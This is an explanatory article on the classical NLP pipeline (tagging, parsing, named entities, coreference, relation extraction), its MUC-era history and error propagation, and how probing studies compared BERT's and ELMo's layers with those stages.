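# The classical NLP pipeline as a reference for what neural language models compute: named entities, coreference and relations

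## What did each stage of the classical pipeline do?

The classical pipeline is a design for programs that analyse text in a fixed series of stages. Each stage is a separate component that takes the results of earlier components as its input. One component splits the text into words, and another marks each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Later ones work out the grammar, pick out the names, connect pronouns with the people they stand for and finally extract facts, such as who was born where. People built natural language processing (NLP) systems this way for decades, though the number and order of stages varied between systems.

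Neural language models have no built-in pipeline stages. They learn by predicting missing or following words in large amounts of text, without being told what a noun or a name is. Yet *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported that the kinds of information the old stages produced appear at successive depths inside BERT, a language model from Google. They appear in roughly the old order, with parts of speech earliest and coreference (the linking of pronouns and names) last. This gave researchers a hypothesis about how language models process text, and testing it requires knowing fairly exactly what each stage was supposed to produce.

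The stages are still taught, and *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, gives most of them a chapter each. Stanford CoreNLP, a free toolkit described in *The Stanford CoreNLP Natural Language Processing Toolkit* (Manning, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2014), is a good example of a working pipeline. It takes in raw text. Each component adds its analysis to a shared record, and later components read what they need from that record.

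Two sentences can illustrate every stage: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She later worked at the University of Paris." The pipeline needs seven steps to extract the two facts a human reader learns about Curie, her birthplace and an employer.

### Words and grammar

Tokenisation takes a string of characters and returns a list of tokens, which here are words and punctuation marks. It only splits the text, so it has no label set. The Curie text yields sixteen tokens, counting each full stop as one. A related step splits the list into sentences, which is slightly harder than it looks because the full stop in "AMR Corp." may or may not end a sentence.

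Part-of-speech tagging assigns exactly one tag to each token. Universal Dependencies, a scheme meant to work across languages, has 17 tags, while the Penn Treebank set for English has a core of 36 and distinguishes, for example, the past tense of a verb from its participle. Tagging is difficult because many words are ambiguous. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities* that "back" can be six different parts of speech, and that between 55 and 67 per cent of running words in two standard English corpora have more than one possible tag. But the possible tags are rarely equally likely, so a program that ignores context and gives every word its most frequent tag is right about 92 per cent of the time, compared with about 97 per cent for good taggers and for people. A high score on this task is therefore weak evidence that a system has made much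 use of context.

A parser takes the tagged tokens and returns a tree for each sentence. A constituency parser groups words into nested, labeled phrases, such as the noun phrase "the University of Paris" inside the prepositional phrase "at the University of Paris". A dependency parser attaches every word except the root to another word, its head, and labels the connection. The root is usually the main verb. The table shows the output of the tagger and of a dependency parser for the example, both in Universal Dependencies labels. Its last column shows the output of the next stage.

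| Token | Part of speech | Head | Connection to head | Name label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie | PROPN | born | nsubj:pass | B-PER |
| Curie | PROPN | Marie | flat | I-PER |
| was | AUX | born | aux:pass | O |
| born | VERB | – | root | O |
| in | ADP | Warsaw | case | O |
| Warsaw | PROPN | born | obl | B-GPE |
| . | PUNCT | born | punct | O |
| She | PRON | worked | nsubj | O |
| later | ADV | worked | advmod | O |
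| worked | VERB | – | root | O |
| at | ADP | University | case | O |
| the | DET | University | det | O |
| University | PROPN | worked | obl | B-ORG |
| of | ADP | Paris | case | I-ORG |
| Paris | PROPN | University | nmod | I-ORG |
| . | PUNCT | worked | punct | O |

PROPN means a proper noun and ADP a preposition. "nsubj" marks a subject, "nsubj:pass" the subject of a passive verb, "obl" a noun that tells where or when something happened, and "flat" each word of a personal name after the first. "University" is tagged PROPN here only because it is part of a name.

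### Names

Named entity recognition (NER) finds the spans, or continuous stretches of tokens, that name something and gives each a type. Its input is the token list, usually with the part-of-speech tags and often with a gazetteer, a long list of known place names. The four most common types are person (PER), organisation (ORG), location (LOC) and geo-political entity (GPE), which covers countries, states and cities. Many systems add dates, times and sums of money, which are not names in the ordinary sense. For the example, NER outputs "Marie Curie" as PER, "Warsaw" as GPE and "University of Paris" as ORG.

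The table shows the same result token by token. B marks the first token of a name, I marks a token inside one and O marks everything else. Each type has its own B and I labels, so a system with *n* types needs 2*n* + 1 labels, or nine for the four common types. This turns the search for spans into ordinary tagging, but a program still has to get both the boundaries and the type right, and the type may depend on the rest of the sentence. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "Washington" is a person when he "was born into slavery", an organisation when it leads a series of games, a location when a visitor arrives there and a geo-political entity when it passes a law.

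CoreNLP runs named entity recognition (NER) before parsing, whereas Tenney and colleagues list it after. Either order works, since a system can find names without a parse tree and parse sentences without knowing the name types.

### Roles, references and relations

Semantic role labelling marks who did what to whom. For each verb, it takes the sentence (in older systems along with its parse) and returns the spans that fill the verb's roles. The usual labels are numbered: ARG0 is roughly the doer, ARG1 the person or thing affected, and labels beginning with ARGM cover circumstances such as time (ARGM-TMP) and place (ARGM-LOC). The Curie text has two verbs to label:

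- born: ARG1 "Marie Curie", ARGM-LOC "in Warsaw"
- worked: ARG0 "She", ARGM-TMP "later", ARGM-LOC "at the University of Paris"

Both sentences begin with a grammatical subject, but only the second sentence's subject performs an action. The role labels stay the same when the wording changes, so Curie is still ARG1 in "Warsaw is where Marie Curie was born".

Coreference resolution groups the expressions that refer to the same thing. In the terms that Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use in *Coreference Resolution and Entity Linking*, each such expression is a mention, an earlier mention to which a pronoun points back is its antecedent, and the group is a cluster. The stage therefore has two jobs, finding the mentions and clustering them. Its input is the whole text, not one sentence at a time, usually with the names and parses already in place. There is no list of types to choose from; for any two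 mentions the answer is that they corefer or that they don't. The output for the example is three clusters:

- {Marie Curie, She}
- {Warsaw}
- {the University of Paris}

The choice is easy here because "She" must refer to one person, and Curie is the only candidate. In other sentences, the choice can be very hard. In "The city council denied the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", the grammar allows "they" to mean either the council or the demonstrators. Readers take it to mean the council, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", they take it to mean the demonstrators.

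Relation extraction identifies the relations that a text states between entities. The plainest procedure, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) set it out in *Information Extraction*, is to find all the entities, form pairs of them, usually within one sentence, and have a classifier decide for each pair whether a relation holds and which. The labels come from a fixed inventory, and inventories differ a good deal. The ACE evaluations used 17 relations, among them employment. The TACRED dataset has 41, including a person's city of birth, plus a "no relation" label that covers about 80 per cent of its 106,264 examples. A third dataset, from the SemEval competition of 2010, has nine relations between ordinary nouns, such as that between a factory and the suits it makes. This last is the one that Tenney and colleagues used for BERT, so "relation" in their results does not mean facts of the born-in kind.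 With an inventory that covers both facts, the output for the Curie text is two triples:

- (Marie Curie, city of birth, Warsaw)
- (Marie Curie, employment, University of Paris)

Older relation classifiers used the output of nearly every earlier stage. Their inputs included the types of the two entities, whether each mention was a name, a descriptive phrase or a pronoun, the words between the mentions, and the path between them in the parse tree. For Curie and Warsaw, that path includes the word "born", which is nearly enough to identify the relation.

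The employment fact depends on coreference resolution because its sentence refers to Curie only as "She". Even a flawless relation extractor working within that sentence can only return (She, employment, University of Paris), which is useless as an entry in a database of people. The fact can be assigned to Curie only after coreference resolution has put "Marie Curie" and "She" in the same cluster. Role labelling has the same limit, since it marks "She" as the one who worked but doesn't identify who she is.

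Now suppose that coreference works perfectly but the name finder cuts "University of Paris" down to "Paris". The shorter span is also a valid name, but it refers to a city, so its type changes from ORG to GPE. The relation extractor needs an organisation as the employer, but its input is now a person and a city. The ACE relation that typically joins those two types is physical location, so the extractor may output that Curie was in Paris, or it may return nothing. Either way the employment relation is lost, and the later stages can't recover it because they work from the shortened span. The birthplace is unaffected by either error, because a failure in one stage damages only the later results that depend on it.

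In CoreNLP's code, every component declares which earlier results it requires and which results it supplies. According to Stanford NLP's documentation, the relation component annotates relations between the entities that the NER system produces.

### Precision, recall and F1

Part-of-speech taggers get a simple accuracy score, the share of tokens with the right tag. That would flatter a name finder, since most tokens belong to no name and a program that found nothing would still be right about them. The usual measures for names and relations are therefore precision, the share of returned answers that are correct, and recall, the share of the correct answers that the system returned. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

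$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The system that returned "Marie Curie", "Warsaw" and "Paris" got two of its three answers right, and there were three names to find, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3. The shortened name counts as both a wrong answer and a missing one. If the relation extractor returns only the birthplace, its precision is 1 because its single answer is correct, but its recall is 0.5 because it found one of two relations. Its F1 is (2 × 1 × 0.5) / 1.5, or about 0.67. This is lower than the ordinary average of 0.75 because F1 is a harmonic mean, which is pulled towards the lower figure.

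Tenney and colleagues scored all their tasks with micro-averaged F1, which pools the decisions for all labels before calculating the score. Using the same metric does not make the tasks equally hard, so an F1 of 0.9 on one task is hard to compare with 0.9 on another.

### What a transformer holds at each layer

Nearly all the models in this line of research are transformers. A transformer also begins by cutting text into tokens, though its tokens are often pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is initially the same wherever the token occurs. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors. The vector for one token after one layer is called a hidden state, so a text of 16 tokens in a model with 12 layers gives 16 × 12 hidden states, not counting the starting vectors.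 BERT comes in versions with 12 and 24 layers, and some other models have 96 or more.

Information moves between tokens by means of attention. In the simplified form that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give in *Transformers*, the attention output for token *i* is a weighted sum of the vectors of the tokens available to it:

$$a_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector of token *j* from the layer below, and the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is larger the better the vectors of tokens *i* and *j* match. The weights for each token add up to 1. (A real layer first multiplies the vectors by learned matrices and computes several such sums in parallel.) If the weights from "She" to "Marie" and "Curie" are large, the new vector for "She" contains much of the information in those two vectors. This is the closest a transformer comes to looking up an antecedent. Each layer also adds its output to the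 vector that came in, instead of replacing it, so information from an early layer may still be present many layers later, though later additions can obscure it.

*Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) distinguishes encoder models such as BERT, where each token's vector can draw on the words on both sides, from decoder models such as GPT, Claude and Llama, where it can draw only on the words before. Encoders learn by filling in masked words, and decoders learn by predicting the next word. In a decoder, the hidden states of "University" cannot reflect that "of Paris" follows, so a test for the full name has to look at the token "Paris". In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", a decoder's hidden states for "it" cannot show at any layer whether "it" is the chicken or the road, because the sentence might have ended in "wide". Comparing the two types token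 by token can therefore show a difference in stage order that comes only from which words each model could use.

### Reading a stage's result with a probe

Hidden states are just numbers, and nothing in them carries the label "proper noun". To find out whether the information is there, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from the hidden states. They run the model on text that people have annotated by hand, save the hidden states of one layer, train the probe on part of them and test it on the rest. In the simplest case the probe is linear:

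$$\hat{y} = Wh + b$$

where *h* is the hidden state, *W* a matrix of weights, *b* a vector of constants and $\hat{y}$ a score for each label. For the 17 Universal Dependencies tags and the smaller BERT, whose hidden states have 768 numbers, *W* has 13,056 entries, which is tiny next to the model. The model itself stays frozen throughout. If training could alter it, the model might rearrange its hidden states to suit the task, and the result would no longer tell anything about what it had learned from predicting words.

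The same idea extends to stages that concern spans or pairs of spans. A coreference probe takes the hidden states of "Marie Curie" and "She" and predicts whether they refer to the same person. A relation probe takes those of "Marie Curie" and "Warsaw" and predicts the relation between them. Tenney and colleagues cast all their tasks in this form, which they call edge probing. Edge probing leaves out the work of finding the spans, which was part of the original pipeline. An entity-type probe is given the span "University of Paris" and doesn't have to distinguish it from "Paris", so the error that lost the employment relation above cannot occur.

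Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, from a research group that studies the internal workings of neural networks, notes that high accuracy with a linear probe shows that a simple transformation can extract the information, but does not prove that the model uses it. Tenney and colleagues gave the same warning about their own results, and added that information may be present even where a probe fails to find it.

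### Three things that "follows the pipeline" may mean

The statement that a network follows the classical pipeline can be any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that a probe can recover the results of the stages from the network's hidden states, for example that "Warsaw" is a city, that "She" is Curie and that the university employed her. This could be true even if all three pieces of information appeared at the same layer, or in a different order from the pipeline's.

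A stronger claim is that the results appear in pipeline order as one goes up through the layers. The type of a name becomes readable first, then the link between "She" and "Marie Curie", then the employment relation. Testing this requires some way of deciding at which layer a result has "appeared", which is not straightforward when information builds up gradually or when easy examples become readable at earlier layers than hard ones.

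The strongest claim is that later stages depend on earlier ones. On this claim, the network uses its identification of "University of Paris" as an organisation and "She" as Curie to work out the employment relation, so spoiling either result inside the network would make the relation fail, as it does in CoreNLP. This is more specific than saying that layer 10 depends on layer 5 for its input, which is true of every transformer. A network could satisfy the ordering claim but not this one. It might settle the type of the name early and then, in higher layers, get the relation directly from the words "worked at", without using the type. Probes cannot distinguish the two cases because they only read the hidden states. A researcher has to intervene by deliberately changing the hidden states or layers and observing what happens to the output.

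All three claims hold in CoreNLP because programmers built it that way. Nobody built language models to satisfy these claims, so evidence for one claim does not establish the next.

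## Where did the staged design come from, and why did builders move away from it?

The division of information extraction into names, coreference and relations owes much to a series of competitions, the seven Message Understanding Conferences (MUC). A US Navy laboratory, and later the defence research agency DARPA, sponsored them between 1987 and 1998. A research group could attend only if it had entered a program in the evaluation. The organisers handed out sample texts and later unseen ones, and from the second conference on they scored each program's output against answers prepared by hand.

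At first, programs had only one task, which was to read reports of naval engagements or, from 1991, terrorist attacks, and fill in a form for each event. The form had slots for what had happened, who did it, where and when. It grew from 10 slots in 1989 to 47 in 1993, and most groups spent six months adapting their programs to the 1993 version. The best result that year was a recall of 57 per cent and a precision of 64 per cent. Few customers seemed likely to pay for six months of a developer's time to get that result, especially as much of the work couldn't be reused for another subject.

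In December 1993 a planning committee therefore broke up the task for the sixth conference, MUC-6. According to Grishman and Sundheim's *Design of the MUC-6 Evaluation*, the pieces had different purposes. The committee chose named entities because a name finder would be useful by itself in almost any subject area and looked achievable soon. "Template elements", which collect the information in a text about each person or organisation, were meant to let a group write that code once and keep it when the events of interest changed.

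Coreference was included for a different reason: the committee worried that programs were getting by on local pattern matching, and it wanted to measure the internal processing of a language understanding system. It planned three such tests, on coreference, word senses and predicate-argument structure (roughly, which phrases go with which verb). Trial annotation revealed problems with all three. Only coreference survived, partly because its problems looked the easiest to fix and partly because most extraction programs did not build full predicate-argument structures. The members knew they were assuming which structures a program should compute, and researchers who look for coreference inside BERT make a similar assumption. The members acknowledged that the technology might develop very differently and that their internal tests might prove "irrelevant distractions".

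MUC-7 added a relation task in 1998, with just three relations, all involving organisations: employee of, product of and location of. It would have covered Marie Curie's job but not her birthplace. Chinchor, in *Overview of MUC-7/MET-2*, lists the best result for every task in English:

| Task | MUC-6 (1995) | MUC-7 (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Named entities | F1 97 | F1 94 |
| Coreference | recall 63, precision 72 | F1 62 |
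| Template elements | F1 80 | F1 87 |
| Template relations | – | F1 76 |
| Events (the old form-filling task) | F1 57 | F1 51 |

These scores are upper limits, so the winning name finder at MUC-6, which scored 96.42, appears as 97. Differences between the columns don't show a trend, because the texts, subjects and some task definitions changed between the two conferences.

On names, the best program at MUC-6 scored just below the 96.68 that two human annotators scored when compared with each other. Sundheim's *Overview of Results of the MUC-6 Evaluation* said that the problem looked solved for the common types of name. But the test set was 30 articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, and when the winning group ran its program on the same articles in capital letters, its F1 fell by nearly ten points. At MUC-7 the annotators did significantly better on names than the programs. Coreference was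 hard for people as well. Two annotators who marked the same articles independently agreed with a recall of only 80 per cent and a precision of 82, so a program's recall of 63 and precision of 72 were closer to the practical limit than a comparison with 100 would suggest.

The split largely worked for the organisers. Groups could enter the tasks they were good at. Of the 16 groups at MUC-6, 15 tried the named entity task and seven tried coreference. Those that attempted the event task had about four weeks to adapt to a new subject, changes in company management. Most scored about as well as the best systems from earlier conferences, although Grishman and Sundheim caution against comparing scores across subjects too closely.

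The Automatic Content Extraction (ACE) programme, which followed MUC, changed the boundaries between tasks again. ACE required systems to find every mention of an entity, including pronouns and descriptions such as "the physicist", and to group the mentions. This combined most of MUC's name and coreference tasks into one. ACE's relation task, and later its event task, built on this combined task. Cunningham's survey *Information Extraction, Automatic* also covers ACE but keeps MUC's five tasks as its five types of extraction.

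### Builders never agreed on one order

MUC defined tasks and left the design of the programs to the participants. FASTUS, which SRI International built for the 1992 conference, is a good example of how a staged program worked and of why people liked them. SRI's previous entry, TACITUS, tried to understand the whole text and took 36 hours to process 100 messages. FASTUS took less than 12 minutes. It was a cascade of finite-state machines, which are simple pattern matchers that read a sequence from left to right, and each machine worked on the output of the one before. Hobbs, Appelt and colleagues, in *FASTUS*, describe five levels:

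1. Recognise names and fixed expressions such as "joint venture".
2. Group words into short phrases, for example a noun with its article and adjectives.
3. Combine some of these into longer phrases.
4. Match patterns for events, such as a company setting up a joint venture with another company.
5. Merge structures from different parts of the text that describe the same entity or event.

The program's speed also helped development, because the group could test a change within minutes. In three and a half weeks, the group raised the program's F1 on a held-back set of reports from 13.5 to 49.7. In the official evaluation, only one of the other sixteen entrants did significantly better, and its system had been in development for more than five years.

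FASTUS has no full parser and no part-of-speech tagger. Hobbs and colleagues tried a tagger but left it out because it doubled the running time and made much the same mistakes as their phrase recogniser. FASTUS also does most of its coreference after finding the events. For the Curie text, it would first record that "she" worked at the University of Paris and then merge "she" with Curie.

Stanford CoreNLP grew out of the Stanford group's difficulty in combining its own tools. Each tool had a different interface, so the group connected them with custom code until 2006, when it wrote a framework to replace what Manning and colleagues call "this jumble". The framework gave every component the same interface, which made it easy for users to add their own. The 2014 version runs coreference after both NER and parsing. A later example in Stanford NLP's documentation keeps that order and puts "kbp",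 the component that extracts facts for a knowledge base, after coreference. That pipeline therefore extracts relations after resolving pronouns, whereas FASTUS extracts events before resolving them.

When Tenney and colleagues tested BERT, they cited CoreNLP as their example of a pipeline of discrete stages. But the sequence they call "expected" differs from CoreNLP's and includes semantic roles, for which the 2014 CoreNLP has no component.

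| FASTUS | CoreNLP (2014) | "Expected" order in the BERT study |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Parts of speech | Parts of speech |
| Short phrases | Names | Parsing |
| Longer phrases | Parsing | Names |
| Events | Coreference | Semantic roles |
| Merging (coreference) | – | Coreference |

All three put coreference after names and at or near the end, but they differ on whether names come before or after syntax. If the types of names became readable in a neural network before the grammar did, that would violate the order expected in the BERT study but match CoreNLP's. Anyone who claims that a model follows "the" pipeline therefore has to specify which one, at least for names.

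Niu, Lu and Penn, in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, call it "rather naïve" to think that there ever was a classical pipeline. The pioneers of machine translation talked about separate stages for words, syntax and meaning, but by Niu and colleagues' account they held that each stage should avoid deciding too much and should pass as much ambiguity as possible to the next. The strict version came only in the late 1970s and early 1980s, from language technologists who relied heavily on classical logic and from psychologists who thought that the mind processes sentences in separate modules. Its proponents soon began to call it a convenient simplification.

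Their history is brief and relies on other people's surveys, but FASTUS gives it some support, because even this fast, one-way cascade from 1992 put off some decisions. In "Several men kidnapped yesterday were released today", "kidnapped" is passive, but the first four words could equally begin an active sentence. FASTUS labels such verbs "Active/Passive" and uses its event patterns to resolve them later. It keeps both phrases when two overlap, and when it can't identify a name's type, later rules can determine it from context. CoreNLP is closer to the strict staged design, but Manning and colleagues give practical reasons for it, such as getting annotations quickly and making the system easy to learn, rather than a theory of how language has to be processed.

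### How one mistake spreads

The main complaint against pipelines is error propagation, because a component that receives a wrong answer from an earlier stage usually cannot correct it. When Hobbs and colleagues put a spelling corrector at the front of FASTUS, it changed unfamiliar names into ordinary words, so the name finder missed them. At MUC-6, six of eleven systems mistook the advertising agency McCann-Erickson for a person in one article. A system that made this mistake then created the wrong kind of record and was penalised for the whole record as well as for the label. Chinchor, in *MUC/MET Evaluation Trends*, calls this the "linchpin effect", and the organisers kept revising the forms to reduce it.

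The usual way to show how quickly the damage grows is to multiply. Suppose that a fact comes out right only if the name finder, the coreference component and the relation classifier are all right about it, and that they are right 90, 80 and 75 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the share of facts that survive is

$$0.90 \times 0.80 \times 0.75 = 0.54$$

So a system in which every component is right at least three times out of four loses nearly half of the facts.

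The errors are rarely independent, though. A long sentence full of unfamiliar foreign names is hard for every component, so the components tend to fail on the same facts. If their errors overlapped completely, the system would get 75 per cent right, the same as its weakest component. If they never overlapped, the errors would add up to 10 + 20 + 25 = 55 per cent, and the system would get only 45 per cent right. The real figure lies between 45 and 75 per cent, but we can't work out where from the three accuracies alone. Those accuracies can also be too high, because researchers often test a component on hand-corrected input. A relation classifier that is right 75 per cent of the time on perfect names will usually do worse on names from a real name finder.

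Also, not every early error causes a later stage to fail. At MUC-7, the best scores were 87 for template elements and 76 for template relations, but only 62 for coreference, which Chinchor describes as a bridge between names and template elements. If the accuracies of successive stages simply multiplied, the later scores could not be higher than the coreference score. F1 scores are not probabilities, and the best scores may belong to different groups, but Chinchor's plausible explanation is that the programs resolved enough coreference to fill in the template elements reliably. The coreference task tested links between all sorts of noun phrases, and a record about a person or a company needs only some of them.

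### Keeping more than one answer

One remedy is to consider more than the best answer from each component. Finkel, Manning and Ng (2006), in *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors*, treated the pipeline as a chain of probabilities. Their method draws an analysis at random from the first component, favoring likelier ones, and runs the second component on it. It then draws from the second component's answers in the same way and continues to the end of the pipeline. It repeats this process many times and chooses the most frequent final answer.

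Invented numbers for the Curie text show why this helps. Say that the name finder gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "University of Paris" 0.4. An ordinary pipeline passes on "Paris" and loses the employment relation. Now suppose that the relation classifier finds employment with probability 0.1 if it gets the city and 0.9 if it gets the university. Over many runs, employment comes up with probability

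$$0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.42$$

If the remaining 0.58 is split fairly evenly between "located in" and "no relation", employment is the most probable relation, even though the name finder ranked the wrong span first. Finkel and colleagues reported useful gains on semantic role labelling and on deciding whether one text follows from another. However, the method requires running every component many times, and information still travels in only one direction, so the relation classifier's output cannot change the name finder's probabilities.

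Roth and Yih (2004) had already removed that restriction in *A Linear Programming Formulation for Global Inference in Natural Language Tasks*. They trained separate classifiers for entity types and for relations, and postponed the decision until all the scores were in. An optimiser then picks the best-scoring combination of labels that obeys a set of rules, for example that a person can only work for an organisation. If $p(e_i)$ is the probability of a type for entity *i* and $p(r_{ij})$ that of a relation between entities *i* and *j*, the problem can be written as

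$$\max_{e,\,r} \; \sum_i \log p(e_i) + \sum_{i,j} \log p(r_{ij}) \quad \text{subject to the rules}$$

Suppose the type classifier gives "University of Paris" a score of 0.55 as a city and 0.45 as an organisation, while the relation classifier gives employment 0.8 and physical location 0.2. The rules don't allow a city to be an employer. Of the permitted combinations, organisation with employment has the highest product, 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36, while city with location has only 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11. The relation scores have corrected the entity type, which can't happen in a one-way pipeline. However, Roth and Yih took the entity boundaries as given, so their method would not have repaired a name that an earlier program had cut short.

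### Training one network for the whole task

Neural networks allowed a more radical step, which was to drop the intermediate components. Coreference systems had long relied on a parser and a separate program to propose mentions. Lee, He and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution*, started from every possible span up to a maximum length. (The 16 tokens of the Curie text contain 136 spans if one sets no limit.) Their network scores a possible link between span *i* and an earlier span *j* as

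$$s(i,j) = s_m(i) + s_m(j) + s_a(i,j)$$

Here $s_m$ rates how much a span looks like a mention, and $s_a$ rates how well *j* would serve as the antecedent of *i*. A dummy option, "no antecedent", has a score of zero, so the network links "She" to "Marie Curie" only if the score for that pair is above zero and higher than the score for any alternative.

Training uses the correct clusters and adjusts all the parts together. If the network misses a link because it gave "Marie Curie" a low mention score, the correction reaches $s_m$ as well as $s_a$. The system beat the previous best result on OntoNotes, the standard dataset, by 1.5 points of F1 without a parser. It still keeps some of the old staging. Comparing all pairs of spans would take too long, so the network first discards spans with low mention scores and can't recover them in light of later evidence. Niu and colleagues note that edge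 probing, which was used to look for the pipeline in BERT, took its method of turning a span into a single vector from this system.

*A Frustratingly Easy Approach for Entity and Relation Extraction* (Zhong and Chen, 2021) showed that a simple two-stage system could outperform joint systems. One encoder finds the entities and their types. A second, trained separately, processes the sentence again with markers around the two entities being considered, and these markers include the entity types. On two ACE datasets and one of scientific abstracts, this system scored 1.7 to 2.8 points of relation F1 above earlier joint models that used the same pretrained encoders.

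Zhong and Chen's pipeline still propagated errors, but this did less harm than making one set of hidden states serve both tasks, as the joint models did. Their experiments indicated that names and relations benefit from different representations, and that the relation model does better when it receives the entity types as input. Their encoders were also much stronger than anything available to Finkel or Roth, so the first stage made fewer mistakes to pass on to the second.

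Systems from 2025 still come in both designs. GLiNER2, a small open model, handles named entities, text classification and structured records in one network, and users describe the fields they want in a schema. KGGen, which builds graphs of facts from plain text, first prompts a large language model to extract the entities. It then prompts for the relations, supplying the text and the list of entities, and finally merges entries that name the same thing. KGGen is still a pipeline, even though each step may use a model with billions of parameters, and if the first step misses an entity, the second can miss a relation.

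## How was BERT compared with the pipeline, and what was found?

The experiments on BERT grew out of work on an older model. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, a pair of language models that run over the same text. One reads forwards and predicts the next word, and the other reads backwards and predicts the previous one. Each has two LSTM layers, which process one token at a time and carry a running memory along the sentence. The group wanted other programs to use ELMo's vectors instead of ordinary word vectors, so they had to decide which layer's vectors to use.

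A linear classifier tagged 97.3 per cent of words correctly from the first layer and 96.8 per cent from the second. The second layer did better on word senses, such as whether "play" means a piece of theatre or a move in baseball, with an F1 of 69.0 against 67.4. The differences are small, but each layer was better at one task, so using only one would have lost some information. The group therefore let each program learn its own weighted average of all the layers. On semantic role labelling this gave an F1 of 84.8, compared with 84.1 from the top layer alone. The weights were only a practical device at this point, but researchers later used them to measure where a model keeps information.

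Later the same year, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, ran layer-by-layer tests on deeper models. They had an LSTM with four layers, a transformer with six and a convolutional network with 16, which builds each token's vector from a window of nearby tokens. For parts of speech and for phrases they trained linear probes. For pronouns they trained nothing. A pronoun and its antecedent can often replace each other, so the group expected their vectors to be similar. In 904 sentences they picked the earlier noun, matching in number, whose vector was most similar to the pronoun's. (They first subtracted the average vector of the phrase around the pronoun, because similarity otherwise mostly reflected local grammar.)

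Parts of speech were most readable at the first layer of the LSTM, the second of the transformer and the third of the convolutional network. The best layer for phrases was the same or higher, and the best layer for pronouns was at or above the one for phrases, near the top of each model. At their best layers, the models found the right noun for 52 to 57 per cent of the pronouns. Always choosing the first noun that matched the pronoun in number got 47 per cent, and a full coreference system of the time got 64 per cent.

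This already roughly matches the order of the pipeline, although "at or above" allows ties. Peters and colleagues compared it with image recognition networks, whose successive layers also hold increasingly complex features. Names fit the pipeline's order less well. When the transformer supplied vectors to a named entity recogniser, the learned weights fell mainly on the starting word vectors and the first layer, both below the layer where parts of speech were most readable. Weights and accuracies are different measures, so this doesn't establish that names come first, but it was an early sign that they might not have a fixed place after the grammar.

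### Edge probing

These tests used a different method for each kind of information, so their results are hard to compare. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) put many tasks into one format, called edge probing. Each example is a sentence, one or two spans in it, and the labels that apply to them. Part-of-speech tags, phrases and entity types need one span, while dependencies, semantic roles, coreference and relations need two, such as a verb and the phrase that fills one of its roles.

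The probe is the same for every task, apart from its number of spans and labels:

1. It shrinks each hidden state inside the span to 256 numbers, using a learned matrix.
2. It combines the tokens of the span into one vector. This is a weighted sum, and the probe learns which tokens should get large weights.
3. If there are two spans, it joins their vectors end to end.
4. A small network with two layers computes a probability for each label separately, so an example may have more than one label.

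This probe is somewhat more powerful than a linear one because its small network can detect combinations of features, but it has no access to hidden states outside the spans. In "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", for example, a relation probe for "Marie Curie" and "Warsaw" would receive the vectors for those three tokens but not the one for "born". If it still identified the birthplace relation, BERT must have moved the relevant information from "born" into the vectors for "Marie Curie" or "Warsaw".

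Tenney and colleagues compared BERT with the pipeline on eight of these tasks. The table gives the size of each task and the F1 from the edge-probing paper for BERT-large, which has 24 layers. "Starting vectors" are BERT's vectors before its first layer.

| Task | Annotated text | Labels | Training targets | F1, starting vectors | F1, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | OntoNotes | 48 | 2.1 million | 88.1 | 96.9 |
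| Constituents (phrases) | OntoNotes | 30 | 1.9 million | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | English Web Treebank | 49 | 204,000 | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Entity types | OntoNotes | 18 | 128,000 | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| Semantic roles | OntoNotes | 66 | 599,000 | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Coreference | OntoNotes | 2 | 248,000 | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Proto-roles | Penn Treebank | 18 | 7,600 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Relations | SemEval 2010 | 19 | 6,900 | 56.2 | 82.4 |

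Proto-roles are fine-grained properties of the participants in an event. In "Mary pushed John", one label records whether Mary was aware of what she was doing. The relation task has 19 labels, two for each of its nine relations (one per direction) and one for pairs with none of these relations.

Claims about BERT's layers can explain only the difference between the two columns of scores. A probe given only the words of a name, without the rest of the sentence, already scores 91.8 on entity types. All 24 layers add less than five points, so the question of where BERT computes a name's type concerns only the minority of names whose type isn't obvious from the words. The layers add 26 points for relations, the largest gain in the table.

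Much of that gain may be fairly shallow, though, since a word like "caused" strongly suggests a cause-effect relation whatever the grammar. In the edge-probing paper, Tenney and colleagues tested this on ELMo by giving the probe the starting vectors plus an unordered list of the words in the sentence. Adding the list recovered more than 70 per cent of the full model's improvement for relations, and between 20 and 50 per cent for entity types, depending on the model.

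They also checked how much of ELMo's improvement over word vectors came from training. A copy of ELMo with random weights above the word vectors still gave nearly 30 per cent of the improvement, averaged over the tasks, because even a random network mixes some information from neighbouring words into each vector. A probe given the two tokens on either side of each word, without any language model, closed 79 per cent of the gap between word vectors and full ELMo. It closed less of the gap on tasks such as coreference, where information from further away mattered more.

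### The probe starts with the correct spans

In edge probing, human annotators supply the spans. Tenney and colleagues chose this design to isolate one kind of information at a time, and they warned that the scores are not comparable with those of systems that must also find the spans. In the syntactic tasks, the probe labels spans already identified as phrases. Being given the spans matters more for names, coreference and relations, because finding the right pieces of text is a large part of all three tasks.

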